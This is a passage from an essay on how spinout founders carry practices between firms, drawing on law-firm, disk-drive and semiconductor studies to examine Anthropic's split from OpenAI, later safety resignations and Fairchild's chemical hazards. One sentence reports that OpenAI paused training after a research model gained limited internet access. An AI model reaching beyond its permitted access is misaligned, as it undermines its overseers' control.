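Law firms are useful for studying those habits because they have little technology to inherit. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed Silicon Valley law firms over 50 years and found that those with a parent firm were more likely to survive. The advantage was smaller if the parent was failing or if the founders came from several firms. Phillips had reasoned that founders with different backgrounds might have to negotiate between different ways of working. Anthropic's founders came from one lab and xAI's from several, so Anthropic's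 founders should have found it easier to recreate a familiar workplace, including any bad parts.

Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, came closer to measuring a value by testing whether new law firms inherited their parent firms' willingness to promote women. He followed 134 spinouts until each first made a woman a partner. Spinouts promoted a woman sooner if the parent had had a woman partner for a larger share of its history. With that share held constant, they were less likely to promote a woman if the parent had employed women as associates (junior lawyers) for longer. A parent that had hired women for decades but promoted none had in effect a settled practice of keeping them junior, and its former lawyers tended to repeat it.

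If the parent firm had a woman partner for ten percentage points more of its history, the estimated yearly rate at which a spinout promoted its first woman to partner more than doubled. But only 18 of the 134 firms ever promoted a woman to partner, and the analysis includes about 30 variables, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Phillips's data also suggest that founders inherit the parent firm's practices more through its routines than through personal example. Founders who had spent more years alongside women partners were not clearly more likely to promote women, but the parent firm's history made a difference even if the women had left before the founder arrived. A founder might, for instance, copy a generous parental-leave policy without noticing that the parent firm passed over the women who used it. Phillips did not observe any particular routine moving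 from one firm to another, so this remains an interpretation.

Some of the resemblance came from the founders' earlier choice of employer. Lawyers who had originally joined firms with women partners were more likely to promote women when they later founded their own, perhaps because they had always favored promoting women. Similarly, people who worried about catastrophe had reason to join OpenAI when it was a nonprofit with a cautious charter, and their caution at a later company may owe little to what they learned at OpenAI.

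Founders who had been associates reproduced their parent firm's pattern more strongly than former partners did. Associates had seen only one way of organising a firm and needed to look respectable, while partners mostly leave because they disagree with how the firm is run. Craig Johnson, a partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley, helped found the Venture Law Group partly to change how lawyers shared work and profits and how they became partners, but his clients noticed no difference in how the new firm dealt with them.

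Johnson's case suggests that senior dissidents change what they fought about and keep most of the rest. If Anthropic's founders followed this pattern, they would have changed how a lab makes decisions about danger and kept OpenAI's methods of building models and raising money. Phillips also found that a parent firm's recent practices influenced founders more than its older ones. Amodei's group left OpenAI after the company had taken Microsoft's money and begun selling access to GPT-3, so they had recent experience of the commercial practices they objected to.

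### Capability and safety in the same hands

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI on making models more powerful and on making them do what people want. In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike co-wrote an influential paper on training AI from human feedback. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward for training the AI. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula.

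Three years later, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who also became founders of Anthropic, led the research on scaling laws at OpenAI. They showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its training data and its computing power grow. With enough data and computing power, doubling a model's size cut the error by about 5%. Tom Brown, another founder, was first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3.

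Human feedback and scaling laws each contribute to both safety and capability. Training with human feedback makes a model less likely to insult its users and much more useful to them. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that year, relied on the same technique. Scaling laws help a lab foresee when a model may become dangerous and prepare for it. They also help investors estimate how much a larger computing budget would improve a model.

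Knowing how to test models is also useful for both safety and product development. To learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon, researchers must get it to perform as well as it can, and the same skill helps in building products. Other knowledge is more clearly useful for one than the other. A technique for training a model at half the cost does little for safety directly. Research into what happens inside a model, which Chris Olah led at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, has had fewer obvious commercial uses.

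Founders take knowledge of both safety and capabilities with them, so they can make a new lab safer but also help it become dangerous sooner. Suppose a lab started by outsiders would need six years to reach the frontier and would then run a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. Its total risk over ten years would be about 4%. A lab started by experienced founders would reach the frontier in two years and run half the yearly risk, but for eight years instead of four, so the head start would cancel the benefit of their greater care and the total risk would also be about 4%.

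### How to tell which gained more

Researchers could borrow the disk-drive method and track two scores for each new lab. One would measure how far its models lagged behind the most capable in the industry, and the other how often they failed dangerously compared with rival models of similar ability. Matching models by ability is important, since a weak model may look safe only because it cannot do much.

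Such scores would still reflect funding as well as what the founders brought with them. A fairer test would compare spinouts with equally well-funded labs whose founders had never worked at the frontier. The spinouts' founders would have added mainly safety if both kinds of lab caught up equally fast but the spinouts' models failed less often, and mainly capability if the spinouts caught up years earlier but their models failed just as often. Researchers would also have to exclude knowledge that was already public. OpenAI published the work on human feedback and on scaling laws before Anthropic existed, so what Anthropic's founders specifically contributed was unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments had failed, and their experience of working together.

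Staff records could show how many people came from safety teams, how many came from teams that trained models, and what each person did in the new lab's first years. A safety researcher who spent those years making a product work would count as a transfer of capability, whatever their old job title.

Safety is harder to measure than capability. Disk-drive researchers could read storage density off a specification sheet. AI researchers have many tests of capability that are nearly as good, but no comparable measure of how likely a lab is to cause a catastrophe. Noisy measures tend to hide real relationships, so even if founders brought as much caution as skill to their new companies, a study would probably detect the skill first.

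## What happens at the firm they leave

When founders leave to use what they learned in a new company, the parent firm loses their skill, and any routines that depended on them break down. The balance of opinion within the firm also shifts, and managers may come under pressure to reform.

Researchers have measured how lost skill and broken routines affect a parent firm's revenue, technology and survival. They have hardly measured the shift in opinion at the firm or the pressure to reform, which matter more for safety. A lab that lost its most cautious people might earn more and become more dangerous.

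### The cost of losing people

The survival advantage of Silicon Valley's law-firm spinouts came partly from what their parent firms lost. Phillips followed 513 firms between 1946 and 1996, of which 333 failed. When a lawyer left to found a competitor, the parent's failure rate rose about fourfold, which would raise the yearly risk for an average firm from 8% to nearly 30%. The estimates imply that the rate was still two and a half times normal five years later and took about 14 years to return to normal.

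The damage depended on who left and what they did next. If one of a firm's four name partners (those whose names are in the firm's name) left to start a new firm, the estimates imply that the old firm's failure rate rose almost fivefold, on top of the harm from losing a name partner for any other reason. A new firm that worked in more than half of its parent's fields of law raised the parent's failure rate about sevenfold, while one that worked in less than a quarter of them raised it by perhaps 50%.

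The best figures on money also come from law firms. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) used government employment records covering the legal industry in ten large American states. High earners were less likely to leave. A 35-year-old man with ten years at his firm had a 5.8% chance of leaving in a given year if he earned $100,000, and a 3.8% chance if he earned $300,000. If he did leave, his chance of joining a newly founded firm was 17% at the lower salary and 22% at the higher one. The table shows how one departure affected the yearly revenue of a firm with 85 people.

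| Pay of the person who left | Went to an established firm | Went to a new firm |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to $100,000 | Small gain | No clear effect |
| $100,000 to $300,000 | No clear effect | Loss of about $193,000 |
| $300,000 to $5 million | No clear effect | Loss of about $1 million |

An average firm of that size took in about $5.4 million, so when one senior lawyer left to start a new firm, it lost nearly a fifth of its revenue. Campbell and colleagues think founders do more damage than people who join established firms, because founders can take clients, colleagues and working methods with them, while people who join an established firm have to fit in. By this reasoning, OpenAI lost more when seven people left together to start Anthropic than it would have if they had gone separately to Google and universities.

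People also leave firms that are already in trouble, which makes departures look more harmful than they are. Cabral and Wang found signs of this among 776 American car makers. A firm that never made a best-selling car had about a 20% chance of closing in an ordinary year, and a 38% chance in a year when it produced a spinout. But their estimates imply that the parent's chance of closing was about 63% if the spinout failed within a year, and only about 29% if it lasted longer, which may not differ from 20%. If lost talent were the main cause, successful spinouts should have hurt their parents most. The pattern looks more like employees leaving firms that were already failing.

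Cabral and Wang found no effect on makers of best-selling cars, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. OpenAI in 2020 had Microsoft's money and the most capable language model, so it was more like those firms than the struggling ones. The departures could still change OpenAI, but were unlikely to destroy it.

### When parents do better

*A Good Riddance?* (McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee, 2009), a study of hard disk drive makers, found that having a spinout improved the parent firm's technology on average. But when the spinout was technically sophisticated, the parent's technology suffered at first, though the parent eventually overtook firms that had produced no spinouts. Both the early harm and the later gain were larger when the spinout was more successful.

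McKendrick and colleagues offer two explanations. Established firms get stuck in habits that no longer suit their market, and losing people forces them to reorganise. A successful spinout also makes its parent look like a good place for ambitious people to work, which helps the parent hire.

Firms in some places may be unable to replace the people who leave. Capone and Morrison (2020), in *Spinoffs and parents in clusters*, found that Italian motorcycle makers in Milan and around Bologna and Modena survived longer after producing a spinout, but those in Turin did worse. They suspect that workers in Turin were harder to replace because Fiat, which grew from about 3,000 employees before the First World War to 57,000 in 1938, hired much of the city's skilled labour. Their evidence for this is indirect, but if they are right, a lab can recover from losing engineers more easily than from losing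 AI safety specialists, who are few and whom several other labs also want to hire.

The result most relevant to a split over safety comes from car makers. *When Do Spinouts Enhance Parent Firm Performance?* (Ioannou, 2014) studied the American auto industry from 1890 to 1986 and found that parent firms performed better after spinouts that refocused them on their core business or ended a conflict among their leaders.

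When leaders at a car company stop arguing, they can concentrate on making cars. At a frontier lab, the argument may be about whether a model is safe to release, and once one side leaves, the lab can release models sooner. An improvement like the one Ioannou measured in car makers could therefore be a warning sign at an AI company.

### Who is left to object

In Klepper and Thompson's model of disagreement, a firm follows a weighted average of its managers' opinions. The model suggests that a departure changes current policy less than one might expect, because the remaining managers have already heard the dissident's evidence and keep using it. In their example, the firm's strategy moves from about 3.3 to 3.0 when a dissident whose estimate is 4.4 leaves. The firm loses more later, because its best-informed person is no longer there to notice new evidence.

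A lab's decisions may also depend on whether the number of objectors reaches a threshold. Suppose 20 senior employees would object to a risky launch, and the chief executive backs down only if at least 16 do. If seven of the objectors resign, 13 remain and the launch goes ahead. If the lab hires seven replacements and a fifth of them share the same worries, that adds only one or two objectors, still too few to stop the launch.

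Reform at the parent firm could offset the risk that a new lab adds, but it would have to be substantial. In the earlier example of two equally risky labs, the parent would have to cut its own risk from 10% to about 6.3% to offset the careful third lab, if the other lab changed nothing. If the people who left did not start a lab, any improvement at the parent would reduce the total risk.

### Exit and voice

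In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of responding to an organisation in decline. People can exit, by resigning or buying from someone else, or they can use voice, by protesting from inside in ways that range from grumbling to revolt. Hirschman thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice.

Hirschman had seen this with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about good service moved their goods by road, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. The lost revenue mattered little because the state covered the railway's losses. Some governments have encouraged exit because it removes critics. Latin American rulers often let their opponents go into exile, a custom he thought came close to a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

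A frontier lab with rich investors is a little like the Nigerian railway. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes how the railway lost its most vocal customers to trucks but had little reason to improve, because public money covered its losses. At the lab, the staff who care most about danger are the first to leave, and investors' money keeps it running without them.

Hirschman also argued that the possibility of exit makes protest more effective, since managers pay more attention to people who might leave. Someone with a good alternative is less willing to stay and argue, but has more power if they do. In a 1993 article on the fall of East Germany, he went further, arguing that the flight of thousands of people in 1989 prompted street protests by others who wanted to stay.

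A threat to resign works when the firm's expected loss from ignoring it is greater than the cost of giving in. Suppose losing a researcher would cost a lab $20 million, and she has a 50% chance of leaving if her managers ignore her. They should be willing to spend up to $10 million to keep her. If she wants them to delay a product at a cost of $100 million, her threat is too weak. Eleven such researchers acting together could win the delay, because the expected loss from ignoring them would be $110 million.

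In November 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision by threatening to leave together. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within five days, so the staff did not have to leave. But the board they defeated was responsible for putting OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and many of the staff stood to make money from a planned sale of shares. Safety researchers are a small part of the workforce, and few of them could stop a product launch by resigning.

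Anthropic's existence affects both sides of Hirschman's argument. OpenAI's safety staff can threaten to resign more credibly because they can do similar work at Anthropic for similar pay, but that option also gives them less reason to spend months on an unpleasant fight at OpenAI.

Staying also carries a risk. Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but would not resign over it. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, expecting their objections and feeling no need to act on them. A safety team that always objects and never leaves could end up in the same position. Its presence might even reassure outsiders that the lab has considered the dangers of its work.

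Hirschman also noticed that people cannot fully exit from some harms. A researcher who resigns from a careless lab can still be harmed by it, unlike a shopper who gives up a bad brand of toothpaste. This gives her a reason to stay and fight, or to keep protesting after she leaves. Whether former employees can protest depends partly on the agreements they signed.

### How employers respond

Companies can use pay to try to keep people. *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012), the published version of the law-firm study by Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, recommends tailoring pay to the high performers who would do the most damage by founding a firm. Their 2009 paper mentions that Google was developing algorithms to identify employees who might leave, before those employees knew it themselves. AI labs pay senior staff largely in shares that they earn over several years, which discourages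 them from resigning and also gives them a personal stake in the success of the next product.

A non-compete clause prevents an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Later evidence supports part of his argument. Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average for that industry in large American cities. Computer workers elsewhere in California also changed employers often, but workers in the state's other industries did not, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

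Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began enforcing non-competes apparently by accident, when legislators repealed an old ban in 1985 as part of a wider reform. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that enforcement reduced job changes among Michigan's inventors by about 8%. In a 2018 study of spinouts, Evan Starr, Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara found that states with stricter enforcement had fewer spinouts in their parent firms' industry, but that those spinouts started larger and grew faster. Strict enforcement may therefore be least likely to stop the well-funded founders who could build a frontier lab.

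Because OpenAI is based in California, it could not have used a non-compete to stop the founders of Anthropic. Google DeepMind's staff in London have less freedom. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some of them had paid non-competes of up to a year. These clauses delay new competitors, which might help safety if competition makes labs hurry. But they also make it harder for cautious employees to leave, which gives managers less reason to listen to them.

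Employers can sue instead. Rajshree Agarwal, Martin Ganco and Rosemarie Ziedonis measured how often American semiconductor firms sued over their patents. When inventors left a firm with a reputation for suing, their new employers built on the old firm's patents less than they otherwise would have, especially if the new employer was a start-up. The researchers later found that such a reputation also leads more inventors to stay, though the very best still leave. AI companies have begun to sue too. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets.

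Lawsuits and non-competes mainly protect a company's technology. Exit agreements can protect its reputation by paying departing employees to keep quiet. They may be the worst of these measures for safety, because an employee who signs one is free to start another lab but not to warn the public about the old one.

### OpenAI after the 2020 split

OpenAI did more safety work after Amodei's group left, at least in public, which suggests that exit doesn't simply silence the cautious side. Jan Leike joined in January 2021 to lead research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. A year later his team and others published their work on training language models with human feedback. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023, and let outside researchers examine it.

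In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The departures had opened senior jobs, and OpenAI filled at least one with someone who cared a great deal about safety. That part of the change follows from the split, but the rest is harder to attribute because OpenAI grew from a small laboratory into a company of about 770 people in those three years, and almost every kind of work there expanded. Its models also became more capable, which gave anyone in charge more reason to test them. Nobody has published figures showing whether safety staff grew or shrank as a share of the company.

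Over the same period OpenAI became more of a product company, releasing ChatGPT less than two years after the split. Amodei's group had opposed this direction, so their departure may have made the shift easier, as Ioannou's findings would suggest. But Altman had won those arguments before the group left, and Microsoft's investment had already committed OpenAI to earning money. The conflict also continued after the split, and Sutskever, who had stayed in 2020, helped the board dismiss Altman three years later.

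### The end of the superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had often struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received anything close to the 20% OpenAI had promised, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

This is the clearest case of a departure weakening safety work at the parent firm, but the team was already short of resources before its leaders left, and the shortage helped drive them out. Their resignations then removed the people with enough standing to defend the team. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over its alignment research and left for Anthropic in August.

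Further losses followed the departures at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, estimated in August that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and some of the people he no longer counted had moved to other work there. In October, as Miles Brundage was leaving, OpenAI disbanded another team, the one he led, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for such systems.

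OpenAI also added oversight. Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, its board created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and it became an independent body with the power to delay a release. The timing suggests the committee was a response to the resignations. But OpenAI was starting to train a new flagship model and had been rebuilding its board since November 2023, so it may have wanted such a committee anyway.

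### The exit agreements

Departures had a more certain effect on OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many employees were worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

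Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to take away former employees' shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the threat and that he had signed. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

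Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI, a journalist exposed its terms, and the company withdrew them. Before the report, OpenAI had shown no sign of planning to drop the terms. Kokotajlo gained his influence by leaving and continuing to speak, a combination of exit and voice that the agreement had been written to prevent.

The change also made later protests less risky. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements and give staff a safe way to report dangers.

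But a contract term is easy to withdraw. OpenAI gave up a means of punishing its critics, and it lost little by doing so once the public knew about the term. It did not promise to slow a launch or give its safety researchers more computing power, the issues Leike had raised.

### David Robinson's resignation

More than two years later, David Robinson made a similar complaint. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He repeated on American public radio that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

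Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. In its reply, OpenAI said it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices, but did not concede his point about culture or name anything it would do differently because of him.

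OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Robinson's essay cannot have caused the pause, because it appeared two weeks later.

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Rapid hiring explains some of that, but few of the people deciding in 2026 how carefully to launch a model had heard the arguments of 2020 firsthand. New staff can learn a safety rule from a document, but they learn how much weight to give it when a launch is late by watching colleagues who have insisted on it before, and many of those colleagues had left.

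## The semiconductor industry after Fairchild

Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of transistors and chips, lost senior people to new rivals for almost thirty years, and historians have traced who left, when and why. The chip industry also used large quantities of poisonous chemicals, so its history shows what happened to safety in the everyday sense of preventing burns, leaks and illness as one company's staff spread into dozens of firms.

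### From Shockley to Intel

William Shockley, who had helped invent the transistor at Bell Labs, opened a laboratory in the mid-1950s in the part of California where he had grown up. *Silicon Valley* (Klepper, 2007) calls him an excellent judge of talent and a dysfunctional manager. Eight of his recruits wanted to make transistors from silicon, but Shockley dropped that project for a device of his own, which proved hard to manufacture. In 1957 the eight left, which Shockley called a betrayal, and founded Fairchild with money from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a military contractor that owned the new company.

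Two years later Fairchild's chief, Ed Baldwin, left with ten key employees to start Rheem Semiconductor. Fairchild sued, accusing Rheem of stealing its "cook book", the manual that described its manufacturing process. One of Rheem's key people later told a journalist that the accusation was true, but that the court was less impressed by Fairchild's complaint once it heard how Fairchild's founders had treated Shockley.

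Ten spinouts opened in Silicon Valley from 1959 to 1966, and another 23 in the next three years, among them Intel in 1968. Klepper counts 24 spinouts from Fairchild by 1986, or about one every 15 months. The other Silicon Valley chip makers in his data averaged one every 11 years. The count involves some judgement. Klepper includes National Semiconductor, for example, because a Fairchild manager took over the struggling firm in 1967 and remade it.

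| Spinout | Parent firm | Why the founders left |
|---|---|---|
| Signetics and Amelco, 1961 | Fairchild | Fairchild was slow to develop integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one chip |
| Intersil, 1967 | Union Carbide | The company refused its semiconductor chief stock options |
| Intel, 1968 | Fairchild | Fairchild led research on a denser kind of chip but could not get it into production |
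| AMD, 1969 | Fairchild | A new chief executive brought in his own managers |
| LSI Logic, 1981 | Fairchild | New owners knew little about chips, and Fairchild had abandoned custom designs |

Most of these founders had lost an argument about technology or management, as the theory of disagreement predicts. None of the reasons Klepper gives for the leading spinouts concerns danger to workers or neighbours. Klepper and Thompson note that Intel, whose own founders had left Fairchild, went to great lengths to harass employees who left to start their own firms.

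### How chip-making methods spread

Fairchild's most important method was the planar process, which Jean Hoerni, one of the eight founders, invented in 1959. He protected the transistor by leaving a layer of silicon dioxide, a form of glass, over its surface. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, this made transistors more reliable and replaced handcrafting with high-volume production. Every chip maker eventually adopted the process.

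Founders took such methods with them, and experience at a leading firm seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 73 spinouts whose parent firms ranked among the top 20 producers, 19 reached the top 20. Only two of the 18 spinouts from other firms did, and both had founders who had worked at a top-20 producer.

The methods also spread without spinouts. Under antitrust pressure, Bell Labs' owner, AT&T, had licensed its transistor patents freely and held meetings to teach other companies how to use them. Fairchild licensed its planar process to other companies. Motorola, which was not a Fairchild spinout, became a leading producer by building on work at Fairchild and Texas Instruments.

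Customers forced firms to share still more. Military buyers and computer makers did not want to depend on one factory, so they often insisted on a second source, a rival with a licence to make the same part. In 1970 Intel licensed its first successful memory chip to a Canadian company and sent engineers to help set up production. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer, it also wanted a second supplier, so Intel agreed to share designs with AMD. By the mid-1980s Intel was strong enough to refuse its customers' demands for a second source. It kept its next processor, the 386, to itself, and the two companies fought in court for years.

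Military buyers also raised reliability standards. The contractor for the Minuteman nuclear missile's guidance computer wanted transistors that almost never failed. Some of Fairchild's early ones stopped working if a technician tapped them with a pencil, because specks of metal came loose inside the case. Hoerni's protective layer solved the problem. In 1968 the US military published a standard set of tests for chips, and AMD, founded the next year, promised that all its products, including those for civilian customers, would meet that standard.

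AMD's promise is a close precedent for a race to the top. AMD was a new firm with few designs of its own, and it competed by offering every customer the quality that only the most demanding buyers had required. This worked because customers could test the chips and suffered the consequences if one failed.

### Prices, pace and the decline of Fairchild

The economist John Tilton found that the average price of an integrated circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Spinouts caused some of that fall. After Signetics, a Fairchild spinout, had found customers for its integrated circuits, Fairchild brought out a competing family in 1964, sold it cheaply and overtook Signetics. But most of the price drop came before the wave of new firms in the late 1960s. Texas Instruments and Motorola were also competing hard, and every producer's costs fell as it gained manufacturing experience.

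The new firms' effect on the pace of innovation is harder to see. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. Engineers across the industry treated the forecast as a target, and the Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. About a dozen chip makers had entered in Silicon Valley by 1966 and about 60 by 1975, yet in 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Engineering limits probably affected the pace more than the number of firms did. The new firms did widen the range of chips on sale, and Klepper credits them with pushing older companies into new markets.

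Fairchild had 13% of the market in 1966 and was the only leading producer in Silicon Valley. By 1975 the valley's firms together held 43%, but Fairchild was losing ground to companies its former employees ran. The oil-services firm Schlumberger bought Fairchild in 1979, and National Semiconductor, a Fairchild spinout, took it over in 1987. Klepper thinks the loss of so many people weakened Fairchild. He also describes stingy stock options, a research laboratory cut off from the factory and owners who did not understand the business. These faults drove people away and would have reduced Fairchild's sales even if everyone had stayed.

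### Chemicals in the cleanroom

Semiconductor cleanrooms had less dust in the air than a surgical ward, but their filters and suits protected the chips rather than the workers. Chip makers called their industry clean, yet those in Silicon Valley used two million gallons of acids and over 500,000 gallons of solvents in 1980, according to *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (Lécuyer, 2017). They also used arsine and phosphine, which Lécuyer describes as gases from the trench warfare of the First World War. A 1980 state study put the illness rate in microelectronics at three times the average for Californian industry.

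Most firms left safety to committees of volunteers who had no safety training and could not overrule a factory manager. Fairchild was an exception. Its former safety director, Lee Neal, told Lécuyer that the company had employed safety engineers since 1960. Moore had also assigned chemists in his Fairchild laboratory to work on industrial hygiene. But Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968, did not hire its first safety engineer until 1976, when it had thousands of employees.

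This is only one comparison, and part of it rests on a safety director's memory of his own employer. Still, Intel's founders brought Fairchild's knowledge of chip-making with them at once, while Intel did not have a safety engineer until eight years later. A start-up needs a working process to survive, but in the 1960s it could last a long time without anyone in charge of chemical safety.

The firms changed after outsiders intervened. In 1978 three technicians at Signetics, Marta Rojas, Cathi Hee and Cathy Bauerle, refused to keep working in a laboratory whose ventilation drew in its own exhaust. Managers moved them to the cafeteria, and for almost a year their only task was to walk through the cleanrooms and report whether they could sense chemicals. In March 1979 they asked federal health investigators to inspect the company, and Signetics fired them. Labour activists who hoped to unionise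 the industry took up their case, and the *San Jose Mercury News* publicised it. The local fire department then found more than 900 violations in Signetics' buildings and threatened to close six plants.

Chip makers responded partly by reclassifying acid burns as accidents, which lowered the official illness rate. But they also hired safety professionals, some from the regulators, and installed double-walled gas pipes and electronic sensors. At Signetics, new claims for workers' compensation fell from 870 in 1979 to 108 in 1983. Reclassifying burns cannot easily explain that drop, since an injured worker could claim compensation under either label.

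The safety managers at Intel and Fairchild, with a colleague from the disk-drive maker Memorex, set up a group to share what they had learned. "We are not in competition on health and safety issues," said Intel's manager, Ed Sawicki. The group shared the larger companies' safety programmes with smaller firms. It grew into a national society after engineers from Motorola and Texas Instruments asked to join.

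Signetics, Intel and National all descended from Fairchild, but Lécuyer found that safety engineers won many of their disputes at Signetics and Intel and fewer at National, where production came first. Their shared origin therefore explains little of the difference. The outcome depended on whether top managers backed the engineers, as Moore did at Intel. His example suggests that a founder's concern for safety can carry over to a new company even when the old company's safety department does not.

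### The leak at San Jose

In the autumn of 1981, Neal's team inspected Fairchild's plant in South San Jose, which was only about four years old, and found that a 4,000-gallon fiberglass tank for waste solvents was empty. The mixture had dissolved holes in the tank, and more than 55,000 gallons had drained into the ground over at least a year and a half. The solvents reached an aquifer that supplied drinking water to an estimated 65,000 people, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPL Site Narrative for Fairchild Semiconductor Corp. (South San Jose Plant)*.

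Fairchild reported the leak in December, but the state water board assigned only one employee to it. Lorraine Ross, who lived near the plant and had a baby with a heart defect, read a short newspaper article about the leak and began asking her neighbours about their pregnancies. They reported 31 birth defects and 34 miscarriages, according to Metroactive. In 1985 the state health department put the neighbourhood's rate at three times the Californian average, and Fairchild and other defendants settled a lawsuit the next year. The cause remains doubtful. State epidemiologists concluded in 1989 that the leak was unlikely to have caused the heart defects, given their timing.

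Under pressure from residents and the press, the water board surveyed the area's underground tanks. Investigators found contaminated soil or groundwater at 75 of the 96 sites with solvent tanks, according to *Ground‐Water Contamination in Silicon Valley* (1985). Intel, AMD and National had polluted sites, but so did IBM and Raytheon, which were not spinouts. IBM's contamination was discovered a short distance from Fairchild's, within weeks of it.

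Leaks occurred at 78% of the sites, so a firm's ancestry could not have made much difference. The companies used similar chemicals and followed the same fire code. Since 1939 that code had required companies to bury tanks of flammable liquid, which helped to contaminate the groundwater. Fairchild's safety engineers found its leak but had not prevented it.

Spinouts did affect where the damage occurred. Founders usually stayed close to their old employers, so factories clustered above the same groundwater. A *Health Assessment* of neighbouring Fairchild, Intel and Raytheon sites in Mountain View identified 37 potential sources of contamination in half a square mile. The EPA ordered the three companies to investigate together. Fewer, larger companies might have used as much solvent, but they probably would not have put so many tanks over one valley's water supply.

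Prevention then spread through new storage rules, which fire chiefs, company engineers and activists negotiated. Cities adopted the rules in 1983 and the state adopted them in 1984. New tanks had to have a second barrier and electronic monitoring. The activists also wanted protection for employees who reported pollution, but industry opposed it and the cities left it out.

### The miscarriage studies

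In 1984 a graduate student who worked as a safety officer at the computer maker Digital Equipment told Harris Pastides, an epidemiologist, about several miscarriages at its chip plant in Massachusetts. The company paid Pastides to investigate. By late 1986 he had found miscarriages in about 35% of pregnancies among women in two production jobs, compared with 18% among women who did not work in production.

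The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, sent experts to meet Pastides in January 1987. *American chipmakers had a toxic problem. Then they outsourced it* (Simpson, 2017) reports that they concluded the study had "significant deficiencies". Its size was a real weakness, because it covered only 34 pregnancies among production workers. In a group that small, chance alone commonly shifts the miscarriage rate by about seven percentage points. The association then paid for a much larger study at 14 companies, and IBM commissioned its own.

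*Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) compared the results. Both later projects examined past pregnancies and followed a smaller group of women over time.

| Study | Pregnancies | Extra risk of miscarriage in cleanroom work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment | 34 in production | 98% |
| Industry association, past pregnancies | 904 | 43% |
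| Industry association, women followed over time | 53 | 25% |
| IBM, past pregnancies | 1,174 | 40% |
| IBM, women followed over time | 92 | 30% |

Chance could explain any one of the last four results. The evidence for a real effect is that they agree and that risk varied with exposure. In the association's study of past pregnancies, the risk of miscarriage rose with exposure to solvents containing ethylene glycol ethers, which firms used to print circuits onto silicon. Among the most exposed women, 10 of 33 pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Cleanroom workers who handled neither these solvents nor a fluoride etching mixture had no extra risk.

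Air measurements had not revealed the danger because solvent levels were well below the legal limits. Glycol ethers pass easily through skin and some protective gloves, so the instruments probably missed the main route into the body.

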